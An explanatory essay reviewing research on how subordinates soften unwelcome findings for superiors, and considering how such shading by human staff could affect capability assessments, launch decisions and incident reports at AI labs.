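# How employees shade risk reports toward what leaders want, and what this could mean at AI labs

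## What does it mean to shade a risk report toward what leaders want?

People who work in a hierarchy often adjust their reports toward what they think their superiors want to hear, usually without being asked. Social scientists have studied this habit for more than half a century. It matters for artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable models also assess how dangerous those models are, and the staff who write the assessments work for the executives who decide on release. No public evidence shows that this habit has decided an outcome at an AI lab. The concern is based on a familiar human tendency and on procedures that allow it.

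*Shading* a report or judgment means moving it part of the way toward the answer a leader would like, knowingly or not. It can turn a worrying result into a mixed one, or a mixed result into a reassuring one with caveats, but it rarely turns a bad result into a good one. Shading combines two behaviors that can also occur separately. *Anticipatory compliance* means acting on what one believes a superior wants, without being told to. *Upward distortion* means any change to information, by omission, softening or emphasis, as it passes up a hierarchy. An engineer who guesses that the boss wants a Friday release and stays late to finish complies in anticipation but distorts nothing. A manager who trims a report to hide his own mistake distorts it without much thought for what the boss prefers.

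Anticipatory compliance differs from obeying an order to soften a report, which leaves evidence such as an email or a witness. The pressure can exist entirely in the subordinate's beliefs about the leader, and those beliefs may be wrong. A chief executive who wants to hear bad news can still receive softened reports from staff who have guessed otherwise, and can truthfully deny having asked for them.

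A writer can shade a report without lying, because he need not assert anything he believes is false. Every sentence may be true, while the order of the findings and the choice of adjectives tilt the report toward what leaders want. He may also believe the conclusion. If he knows what impression he is creating, his colleagues can fairly call the report deceptive, but they won't detect the shading by checking each sentence separately.

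Shading is harder to separate from *employee silence*, which means withholding a concern or fact that one could have reported, because leaving a fact out of a report counts as both. A leader who notices that information is missing can ask for it, but a shaded report can make it seem that nothing is missing. *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment* summarizes the views of the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon, who wrote that information does travel upward if passing it on has no unpleasant consequences for the sender, if the superior would find out anyway, or if the superior needs it to deal with their own superiors and would be embarrassed without it. An ambiguous safety result may meet none of these conditions, since it is unwelcome, few people know about it, and it will embarrass the leader only if something later goes wrong.

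Honest error is the hardest of the four to separate from shading. An evaluator who misreads a graph makes a mistake unrelated to anyone's hopes, and it may overstate a danger as easily as understate it. In principle, someone shaded a report if they would have written something different, with the same evidence, had they believed that the leader hoped for the opposite answer. Nobody can test this on a single document, so readers can tell very little from one wrong report about why it was wrong.

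### Influence without an instruction

In *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937), the political scientist Carl Joachim Friedrich gave an early account of how this sort of influence works. He argued that most influence changes what people do "without any outward appearance of change". The person being influenced anticipates how someone else will react and adjusts accordingly, so there is no visible clash.

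Friedrich's example was the British Foreign Office. Its officials discussed almost daily how the public or Parliament would take a given move, and by guessing correctly they avoided having to reverse themselves. When Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior permanent official there, was asked how much public opinion affected foreign policy, he could name only one instance, a dispute over Venezuela, in which the public had forced the office to change course. Friedrich thought Crowe's answer overlooked the influence the public had through those daily discussions. Friedrich's more serious case was the approach of the First World War. Lord Grey, then foreign secretary, hesitated to make Britain's position clear because he believed the cabinet would have to resign if it announced that it was ready to fight alongside France and Russia. In Friedrich's account, Parliament and the public shaped that decision without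 acting.

Friedrich called the general principle the "rule of anticipated reactions", and his later book *Man and His Government* has a chapter on it. The 1937 version is roughly that if an observer sees a person or group get even one decision reversed, that person or group probably influences decisions throughout the setting, including the many that nobody reversed.

The rule implies that a company's executives may influence their safety staff even if they rarely overrule them. Suppose the executives have overruled the staff once in three years. They may nearly always defer to the staff. Or that one occasion may have taught the staff what the executives would accept, and the staff may since have made only recommendations that would pass. A count of overrulings can't distinguish between these explanations. But anyone determined to find hidden influence can treat the lack of visible evidence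 as proof. Friedrich's wording partly guards against this, since it requires at least one visible reversal and even then treats influence only as likely.

A risk report is meant to tell leaders how things stand, whether or not they will like it. A writer who adjusts the findings to the leaders' expected reaction removes much of the reason for having the report. Anticipating a reaction can be appropriate in other kinds of work. For example, a foreign ministry that considers in advance what Parliament will tolerate is arguably acting as it should in a democracy.

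### What AI labs write down, and who decides

Most leading AI developers have published a *safety framework*, a written policy that ties what a model can do to tests, safeguards and decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the core of these policies as "if-then commitments", which require the developer to take certain measures if a model reaches a certain level of ability. The evaluation organization METR introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks were voluntary at first. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that they have since served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

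The "if" is a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which the framework requires more safeguards or review. One threshold in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* concerns whether a model can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI had earlier thought only that its Astra model might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet that threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

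Much of the resulting evidence appears in two kinds of public document. A *system card* accompanies a model's release and describes how the developer tested the model and what the tests found. A *risk report* is a periodic written argument about how much risk a developer's models pose. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Related documents are spreading to earlier stages of development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like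 those used in aviation and nuclear power.

Labs handle these documents in much the same way. Specialists prepare the evidence, a more senior group reviews it, and executives or a corporate body decide. At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft the risk report, and the company then collects internal criticism of the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a formal role in Anthropic's governance. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the risk.

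At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and advises on whether it is safe enough to deploy, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets company leadership approve or reject that advice and has a board committee oversee the decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also dissolved its Preparedness team and gave the work to other groups, according to an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) says that a forum named Launch Review approves model releases at Google DeepMind. For models with potentially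 dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind (2025) said that a corporate governance body must also approve a safety case before general release.

At an AI lab, shading could affect three things. A *capability assessment* is a judgment, based on tests and expert opinion, of whether a model has reached a threshold. A *launch-readiness call* is the decision that a model has been tested enough and has good enough safeguards to be released. An *incident report* is an internal or external record that a system or safeguard failed or caused harm.

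### Where judgment enters when every step is complete

A framework can require staff to run tests, write up the results and send them to a committee, but staff still have to use their own judgment at several points. Two careful people could therefore follow the same procedure and produce different reports.

Employees might start by choosing different tests. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in great detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI's routine tests measure proxies for dangerous ability, and the company supplements them with evidence such as expert consultation and "red-teaming", in which people try to make a model do harmful things. Someone has to decide which extra evidence to seek and when there is enough.

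Evaluators next choose how much effort to put into *elicitation*, which means drawing out a model's full abilities, for instance with better prompts, more tools or more attempts at each task. Too little effort makes a capable model look safer than it is. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison address elicitation. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its own tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. The disclosure contains no indication that anyone's wishes caused the gap. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is sensible but doesn't settle how much effort is enough.

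Someone then has to interpret the results. OpenAI calls the decision about a threshold "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and Google DeepMind (2025) likewise writes of "holistic assessments". When Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, it added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A critical review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the framework still depends on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The objection is fair. A fixed pass mark would remove some discretion, but because the tests are only proxies, a model could fall on the wrong side of the mark for reasons unrelated to danger.

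Classifying incidents requires a different kind of judgment. Under OpenAI's procedures, staff first assess whether an event qualifies as an AI safety incident and how severe it is. They then analyze whether it meets the legal criteria for reporting to authorities. If someone classes an event as a minor malfunction at the first stage, it may never be seriously considered for reporting.

An invented example shows how these choices can add up. An evaluator is testing whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks. There are 50 tasks, and the lab treats a score of 60% as a sign that the model may have reached a threshold. The model solves 26 tasks (52%) with the standard setup and 31 (62%) when the evaluator tries again with better tools. But the grading is doubtful for six of those 31, and without those six tasks the score is 25 out of 44 (57%). A proper rerun would take three weeks, and everyone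 at the lab knows that the launch is in twelve days.

The evaluator writes that the model scored 52% on the standard evaluation, below the 60% mark. An exploratory run with additional tools produced higher scores, but grading problems affected some tasks. The team found no clear evidence that the model has reached the threshold.

Every sentence there is accurate. The evaluator could have written, just as accurately, that the model scored 62% with better tools, which is above the mark; that removing six disputed tasks lowers the score to 57%; and that the team has not had time for the run that would settle the matter and cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold. The two versions differ in which run counts as the main one, and the evaluator chose after seeing both scores. That choice could change the launch decision. OpenAI, for example, has sometimes treated models as having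 crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. A committee with that practice would have reason to require more safeguards after reading the second version, but might approve the launch after reading the first.

Nobody told the evaluator which version to write, and the evaluator may sincerely think the first is the fairer summary. But the first version would still leave the committee more confident than the evidence justifies, even if the model turns out to be below the threshold. An audit of the lab's procedures would probably not catch this, because the evaluator ran the test, reported a score and mentioned the grading trouble. Anthropic's policy provides for a third-party review about once a year, but that review examines whether the company followed its main procedural commitments, not whether its conclusions were right.

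## How strong is the evidence that subordinates shade what they report upward?

The evaluator who led with the 52% score and played down the 62% is invented, so the example isn't evidence that anyone behaves this way. Researchers have looked for the behavior in laboratories and workplaces since at least the early 1960s. They have shown fairly well that people withhold or soften bad news when they talk to the person it affects. They know much less about specialists who write formal reports for their bosses, and much of what they do know comes from employees' descriptions of their own conduct.

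### Reluctance to pass on bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published an experiment that started much of this research. Participants thought they had come to compare deodorants, according to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*. While they worked, they heard that a man named Glenn Lester should call home immediately about some very good news or, in the other version, some very bad news. Lester, who was secretly working with the experimenters, then walked in.

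According to the summary in *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984), 35 of the 36 participants told Lester that he had a message. When the news was good, 82% also told him so, but when it was bad, only 26% did, even after he asked whether they knew anything else about the call. Rosen and Tesser named this reluctance the *MUM effect*, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages".

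Almost everyone in the experiment told Lester something, but most people in the bad-news group gave him a true message that left out the unwelcome part. This is close to what the writer of a shaded report does. The stakes were tiny, though, because Lester was a stranger with no power over the participants, and he could learn the news by calling home whatever they told him. Some participants may also have felt that it wasn't their news to give. And because the 36 participants were split between two versions, each percentage is based on only about 18 people.

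Two years later, Tesser, Rosen and a colleague tested whether what people pass on depends on who is listening. Participants sat in a waiting room with two other people, one of whom was expecting news. Both left, an experimenter brought the news, and one of the two came back. When the person with no stake in the news returned, 85% of participants said that it had come and whether it was good or bad. When the person it concerned returned, every participant passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. If the same pattern holds inside a company, an evaluator might describe a worrying result more freely to a friend on another team than to the executive whose launch it threatens.

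Later experiments recorded how people deliver bad news as well as whether they do. In *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, the communication researcher Jayson Dibble (2008) had participants tell a friend or a stranger what that person had scored on a fake test. Participants waited longer before giving a low score than a high one, and knowing the recipient made no difference. The videotapes also showed that participants questioned the test's validity only when the score was low. They were probably being kind, but an evaluator who looks for grading faults only in unwelcome results would be doing much the same thing, with worse consequences.

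In a further experiment, Dibble added an average score. Hesitation grew more or less steadily as the score fell from high to average to low, so people seem eager to give good news as well as reluctant to give bad news. The delays lasted seconds, and inferring weeks of delay in an office would be a stretch. But there is a little evidence from real work. Dibble cites a study in which staff at an agency for disabled people took longer to tell applicants about a refusal than about an approval.

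### How large is the effect?

Most people who feel reluctant to deliver bad news may deliver it anyway. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked college students to imagine that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam score, which decided whether the friend would graduate on time, and that the friend then asked them about it. On a seven-point scale, the 309 students in the analysis rated their reluctance at 5.44 on average if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed.

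Whether the news was good or bad accounted for about 53% of the variation in how reluctant the students felt, which is a huge effect by the standards of psychology, but only about 11% of the variation in how likely they said they were to tell the friend. A study that measures discomfort will therefore tend to overestimate how much information people withhold. Dibble calls for a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) to compare experiments on what people feel with experiments on what they do.

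Researchers also disagree about the motive. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson asked participants to give test-takers their results. According to The Decision Lab, participants were slower to deliver bad results only when they believed the test-taker could see them doing it. This suggests that they were feigning reluctance so they wouldn't seem callous. In Dibble's experiment, fear of upsetting the friend predicted reluctance much better than fear of blame did, and fear of making a bad impression didn't predict it at all. Both findings may be right, since Bond and Anderson timed behavior, while Dibble asked about feelings toward a close friend.

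*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) was a field experiment on members of the public. Researchers left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Each carried a message that was good or bad for the addressee, and either important or trivial. People who found the cards sent on more of the good news than the bad, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. They would never meet the addressee, so fear of an awkward conversation can't explain the difference.

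A duty to report probably weakens the effect. In an experiment by Head and colleagues, students played middle managers who had to pass a vice president's budget decisions down to their subordinates. The students chose face-to-face meetings for bad news more often than memos or phone calls, although the researchers had expected them to use memos to avoid delivering it in person. Head and colleagues point out that, unlike the people in the Lester experiment, these students had a managerial role and clear instructions to pass the information on. An evaluator at an AI lab also has both. But the experiment recorded only which medium the students chose, so they may have softened the news when they delivered it. It also didn't test whether they would give bad news to a boss.

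Dibble cites earlier work in which people who gave bad news by email reported it more completely and with less distortion than people who gave it in person. Risk reports are written, so the face-to-face results probably overstate how much employees shade them. But an evaluator may also brief the same executives in person, without this protection.

### What reaches the boss

The ideal study would compare what a subordinate knew with what they told their superior. This is difficult in a real company because nobody has a full list of what the subordinate knew. Researchers can make one by inventing a company and having people act out the jobs.

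In 1974, Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts had participants play managers in a personnel department and measured how much information they passed to their superiors. According to *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment*, a 1981 review by Stephen Barndt, the participants passed on about 73% of the information they had, and 72% of the items that independent judges had marked as important. In a 1977 master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, David Boyles and Harvey Wicker had people act out research and development projects. Subordinates passed on 54% of all the information and 63% of the important items in one experiment, and 65% and 77% in the other.

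Barndt concludes, perhaps rightly, that supervisors may be missing a quarter or more of the information they need, but these figures don't establish that anyone was trying to please the boss. In O'Reilly and Roberts's experiment, important items were no more likely to get through than the rest, as one would expect if people were summarizing badly. Barndt himself gives innocent reasons for filtering on projects. Team members often don't know which facts matter to the whole project, and conversations move to other topics before anyone raises the problem. To detect shading, researchers need to compare how often welcome and unwelcome items get through.

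O'Reilly's 1978 study combined laboratory and field research. Barndt cites it as finding that subordinates were biased against passing unfavorable information upward, even when it was important and even when they trusted their superior. This is probably the most relevant result in the older literature, because it concerns unwelcome news, a real hierarchy and a relationship that ought to encourage candor.

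After the space shuttle Challenger was destroyed in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely an engine was to fail. Engineers said between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300, and management said 1 in 100,000, according to The Decision Lab, which suggests that the estimate became more favorable each time someone passed it up. That may be right, and a gap like this is a good reason to investigate. But Feynman's numbers would look the same if the managers had worked out their own figure without asking the engineers, or had heard the engineers' figure and not believed it.

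### Do ambitious people shade more?

If subordinates shade reports to please the people who control their careers, the most ambitious should do it most. In line with this, William Read's 1962 study of industrial hierarchies found that subordinates who were keener to move up communicated less accurately with their superiors. In 1973, John Athanassiades found that people in two occupational groups distorted information more if they had a stronger drive to get ahead or felt less secure, and less if they had more autonomy in their work.

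Later studies found weaker evidence of a link between ambition and distortion. O'Reilly's 1978 study found only slight statistical support for one, and he concluded that ambition did little to explain deliberate distortion. Hugh Burchette and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 1977 after studying four organizations. The link with trust was strong. In Barndt's summary, Read, O'Reilly and Roberts, Burchette's group and O'Reilly alone all found that subordinates who trusted their superior communicated more openly or accurately. The superior's influence was also linked to how openly subordinates communicated, though O'Reilly and Burchette's group thought it much less important than trust.

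Candor may produce trust as well as result from it, since an employee who reports a problem and gets a fair hearing has reason to trust the boss more. Some of these results also rely on employees' own accounts of both their trust and their candor. Employees who like their boss may prefer to think of themselves as honest with him, which would create a correlation even if their reports were no more accurate than anyone else's.

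Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani's 1986 survey also has the weakness of relying on self-reports, but its questions were better than most. It covered more than 300 clerical and managerial employees across eight ranks of a large public utility, all of whom were promised anonymity. According to The Decision Lab, the survey distinguished four behaviors: passing on only some of the information received, emphasizing some parts of a message while shortening others, withholding useful information, and changing information. Employees who trusted their supervisor and found them supportive said they distorted information less, and in particular that they less often passed on only part of what they had received. Those with unclear roles said they distorted it more.

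The evaluator with the two scores emphasized some parts and shortened others. Questionnaires are least reliable for this kind of shading, because someone who sincerely believes a slanted summary is fair will say they don't distort anything. Surveys may exaggerate the link with trust while missing much of the shading that people do without realizing it.

*The Distortion of Upward Communication in Military Organizations* surveyed senior civilian employees of the US Army about their inclination to distort negative information. It found no conclusive link between that inclination and the quality of their relationship with their superior, or any of three aspects of personality, such as how well they tolerated ambiguity. Only a few weak correlations appeared, on parts of the scale. The employees may still have distorted a good deal, because the study tested what predicts distortion and could have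 tested the wrong factors. Even so, a good relationship with one's superior is close to trust, so the result should lower confidence that trust matters everywhere.

### Staying silent

Researchers have separately studied why employees keep concerns to themselves. The best-known figure comes from *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), for which Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees. The employees were recruited from part-time MBA classes and worked in fields such as consulting, financial services and advertising. Thirty-four of the 40 (85%) recalled at least one important concern that they hadn't felt able to bring up, according to a summary by Psych Safety, a site about speaking up at work. Only about half said they generally felt comfortable speaking up. The concern they most often withheld, mentioned by 37.5%, was about the competence or performance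 of a colleague or supervisor.

The 85% figure shows that keeping quiet is a common experience, but it doesn't measure how often people do it, because someone who kept quiet once in ten years counts the same as someone who does it every week. The figure also comes from a small group of business students describing their own memories.

Three studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan linked employees' silence to a sense of powerlessness, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. One was a laboratory experiment, one surveyed healthcare workers, and one surveyed employees in many industries. Fear of how a manager will react also plays a part. SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organizational psychologists, cites work on this fear by James Detert and Amy Edmondson. Their 2011 paper is about rules of self-censorship that employees take for granted.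 Someone who learned such a rule in an earlier job could keep following it under a boss who never set it and wouldn't want it followed.

SIOP adds that apathy may be more common than fear. Employees who think that nothing will change see no point in speaking. If so, much of the silence in these studies comes from employees who have given up on influencing the boss, not from anticipatory compliance. The superior still doesn't hear about the problem. But a lab that wanted to fix it would need to show that it acts on reports, and reassuring people that they won't be punished might achieve little.

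Rank may also not be the reason subordinates shade what they report. The communication researchers Bisel and Kramer asked 234 working adults to respond to an unethical request from a supervisor, a coworker or a subordinate. Most refused by citing company policy and avoided saying that the request was wrong. The requester's rank made no significant difference to how tactful they were, so some of what looks like deference in other studies may be ordinary politeness. Studies that look only at messages to superiors can't rule this out, because they don't compare them with messages to coworkers or subordinates.

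This research is also hard to apply to risk reports. Morrison's review of 158 papers from 2014 to 2021 defines employee "voice" as informal, discretionary communication to people higher up, according to Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*. A risk report is formal and compulsory, though the evaluator can still decide how to word it. Research on voice and silence applies better to informal communication about the report, such as whether a colleague with doubts about the draft mentions them in a meeting.

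Some researchers include softening in their definition of silence. Scrimpshire, Lensges and colleagues (2021), in *Can we talk?*, surveyed employees of a large healthcare organization over three weeks about withholding bad news from a supervisor or blurring its "dirty details". Employees who felt empowered did less of this, particularly where there was less fixation on the bottom line. But the definition groups saying nothing with saying something vague, so the result doesn't show which was rarer among empowered employees.

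### Which findings have held up?

Recent reviews cover far more people than the studies of the 1970s, but they have the same weakness. Peng (2026), in *Mapping the Recent Evidence on Employee Silence*, examined 93 studies published between 2020 and 2025. Most of the 85 quantitative studies relied on employees' reports about themselves, collected at a single point in time. More than half of all the studies took place in Asia, whereas much of the older work is American.

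Peng found that studies agreed most about the effect of circumstances. Employees were consistently more silent where they experienced bullying, injustice or abusive supervision, often because they felt afraid or unsafe. Personality had weaker and less consistent effects. In the older research, trust in the superior likewise predicted candor better than ambition did. This agreement between two sets of studies, decades apart and in different countries, is somewhat reassuring. But they may share an error, since unhappy employees are likely to give gloomy answers about both their boss and their own willingness to speak.

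*Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi, Johnson and Griffin, 2025) pooled 84 studies with 34,975 participants, which is enough to estimate a correlation precisely. But it examined how speaking up and staying silent relate to burnout, so even a sample this large can't show whether the reports those employees wrote were accurate. Peng also notes that researchers rarely test whether silence is ever harmless or useful, so the published work may make it look more damaging than it is.

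The evidence is good enough to expect some shading wherever people report unwelcome results to someone who will be disappointed by them, but it doesn't show what share of safety findings evaluators soften. Neither the 26% who told Lester his news was bad nor the 85% who once kept quiet at work is an estimate of that share. Staff at AI labs have a duty to report, they write their findings down, and colleagues can often see the same data, all of which should make it harder to leave out a bad result entirely. These conditions do much less to stop someone from choosing a reassuring emphasis. Researchers have measured that kind of shading far less often than silence, and people may not notice themselves doing it.

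## Why do people shade judgments they believe are honest?

People can shade a judgment before they write anything down, by talking themselves into a softer conclusion that they then believe and report faithfully. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*, in which wanting a particular answer affects how someone recalls and weighs the evidence. An evaluator who softens a finding on purpose, perhaps to earn a promotion, knows that the report and the evidence disagree, whereas someone reasoning this way doesn't think they are giving up accuracy for anything.

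### How a preferred conclusion comes to feel earned

In the invented example from earlier, a model scored 52% with the standard setup and 62% with better tools, and the lab's warning mark was 60%. Suppose the evaluator knows that the executives hope for a low score. The 52% comes first, and because everyone hoped for a result like that, the evaluator records it without checking the grading. The 62% is an unwelcome surprise, so the evaluator checks the 31 solved tasks one by one and finds six doubtful grades.

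The six faults are real, but the evaluator never thinks to check the first run's 24 failures, where a similar search might have found tasks that the model had actually solved. The evaluator has worked hard and found real errors, so feels entitled to conclude that the higher score is unreliable.

Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people who want a certain conclusion still try to be rational. They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they find one. But their wishes influence which memories, beliefs and rules of inference come to mind. They don't notice this, so they keep an "illusion of objectivity". With a different goal, they might have recalled different facts and justified the opposite conclusion.

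In a 1979 experiment that Kunda reviews, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it didn't. Participants were more critical of the methods of whichever study contradicted them. Their complaints about small samples and missing controls were sensible, but whether they raised them depended on the result. The experimenters had given them a list of possible criticisms, and before participants saw it, a single study swayed all of them, whatever they had believed. People may accept unwelcome evidence fairly readily until they have an objection available, and anyone who tests AI models knows plenty of possible objections.

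Prior beliefs could also explain results like these. Someone with good grounds for a belief should be suspicious of a study that contradicts it, whatever they hope is true. Kunda tried to separate hopes from prior beliefs by having people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risks as serious. Men showed no such difference, though they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine. This suggests that the women who consumed a lot were skeptical because they had something to lose if the article was right. Kunda accepts that many of the other studies in the review can be explained without motivation, but thinks that not all of them can.

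### Knowing what the audience thinks

The heavy caffeine consumers were protecting themselves, whereas an evaluator at an AI lab may care about a test score only because someone else does. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied what happens when people expect to justify their views to another person. Sluga's *Hour of Judgment* describes an early experiment in which Tetlock asked people to take positions on controversial social issues. Those who knew the views of the person they would answer to shifted their positions toward that person's, while those who didn't know thought about the issues in more complex ways. In another experiment, a simulated murder trial, having to justify a verdict stopped people from giving too much weight to whatever they had read first, but only if they knew about this requirement before they saw the evidence.

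Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested these effects together in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. They asked 325 participants about four issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants answered anonymously. The rest expected to defend their opinions to another participant, whom the experimenters described as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. Half of the participants listed their thoughts before stating their positions, and half stated their positions first. Scorers then rated the listed thoughts from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for more complex thoughts. The scale for positions also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for more liberal positions.

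| Expected audience | Position (thoughts listed first) | Position (stated first) | Complexity (thoughts listed first) | Complexity (position stated first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Participants who listed their thoughts before stating a position drifted toward their audience's view, whichever side the audience took. Those who stated a position straight away didn't drift significantly. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people to give the acceptable answer to avoid having to think. Participants seemed to drift because, as they thought, they imagined the other person's perspective and absorbed some of it. If so, an evaluator who spends two weeks on the evidence with an impatient executive in mind could drift further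 than one who answers on the spot.

It is harder to tell whether the participants believed what they said. The thoughts they listed also differed between groups, even though the experimenters had promised to keep these confidential. Participants who expected a liberal audience listed an average of 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, compared with 0.78 for those who answered anonymously. When Tetlock and colleagues adjusted for the listed thoughts, the drift in stated positions shrank but didn't disappear, so it was probably partly sincere and partly politeness.

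The effect of an audience depended on whether people had already taken a position. When participants listed their thoughts before taking one, those facing an audience with unknown views showed the most complex thinking. When they had already taken one, those facing the same audience showed simpler thinking than those with no audience, apparently because they were defending themselves. An evaluator who tells a meeting that a model looks fine may therefore spend the following days collecting reasons to support that judgment.

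These differences are small. A complexity score of 3 means roughly that someone saw two sides of an issue, and even the most self-critical group averaged about 2. Political opinions also have no correct answer, so the experiment can't show that anyone became less accurate.

In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. He said accountability helps only when people answer to an audience they respect, don't know that audience's views, and feel no pressure to defend what they said before. Staff at an AI lab could often guess their audience's views, because they would know from the launch date which answer was convenient.

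### Auditors who knew what the partner thought

Auditors are a closer comparison than people discussing politics with a stranger. They make formal, professional judgments that other people rely on. The company whose accounts they examine pays their firm, and junior staff assess evidence for a partner, a senior member of the firm.

In *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, Wilks (2002) asked auditors to judge whether a company could stay in business. Some learned the partner's view before they evaluated the evidence, and others learned it afterward. Those who learned it before rated individual pieces of evidence as more consistent with the partner's view, and their final judgments agreed with it more.

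Both groups knew the partner's view by the time they gave their final judgment, so both had the same reason to flatter the partner. The timing also shouldn't matter to someone who sensibly treats an experienced partner's opinion as one more piece of evidence. The early group's extra agreement must therefore have come from how they read the evidence. A wish to please may not be the cause, though, because hearing any opinion first may affect how people interpret what they read next.

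In a second experiment, Wilks asked auditors to predict the effect. They expected subordinates to agree with their supervisors, but they didn't expect subordinates to agree more if they learned the supervisor's view earlier. An executive could make the same mistake and mention a hoped-for result at the start of testing, assuming that staff would find out eventually anyway. Kim, in *The impact of hierarchical distance on the level of predecisional distortion*, says this kind of bias may be hard to correct, because asking people to put in more effort can reduce conscious distortion but may not help people who don't realize they are distorting anything.

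Professionals often don't know how far conflicts of interest have compromised them, according to the theory of "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006). *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on how such conflicts affect judgment.

The first involved 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each read five invented cases in which a company had stretched the accounting rules and the rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others, although whether accounts comply with the rules doesn't depend on who hired the auditor. The auditors' own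 valuations also leaned toward the company, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

An eight-point gap isn't large, but the auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". But they had no real client to lose or lawsuit to fear, so the figure is a poor guide to how large the bias is in actual audits.

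In the second experiment, members of the public played the buyer and seller of a fictional company, and each had an agent. All of them read the same information. The agents first gave public advice and then wrote a private estimate of the company's value, which only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure. The panel's figure was $14 million. On average, the sellers' agents privately estimated $17.6 million, and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

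Some agents received a fixed fee, so they gained nothing by favoring their side, but how agents were paid made no significant difference to their private estimates. The agents realized that their role had affected their estimates, but they underestimated how much. Those working for buyers thought it had lowered their estimates by an average of $0.13 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. In the third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only 25% were right. Agents who had chatted with their client beforehand were not significantly more biased than those who never met the client.

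A $3 bonus gave the agents little reason to rethink their estimates. They may also have wanted their private estimates to match what they had just said in public, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge. That would make the experiments weaker evidence that loyalty changes beliefs, but it wouldn't reassure an AI lab much, because evaluators there may also brief executives before finishing their analysis.

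### How much room does the evidence leave?

People can't believe whatever they like. In one experiment Kunda describes, participants saw a man get a perfect score on sample questions for a history quiz. Those who expected to play against him rated his ability lower than those who expected to play on his team, and they thought luck mattered more in the game. But even his future opponents rated him better than average.

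The evaluator faces the same limit. Throwing out six doubtful tasks was enough to take the model's higher score below the lab's mark. If the model had solved 45 of the 50 tasks, throwing out six of its successes would still have left it with 39 out of 44, or 89%. An evaluator just as eager for a low score and just as strict in grading would still have had to report that the model was above the mark. Shading therefore matters most near a threshold, where a small change can alter the decision.

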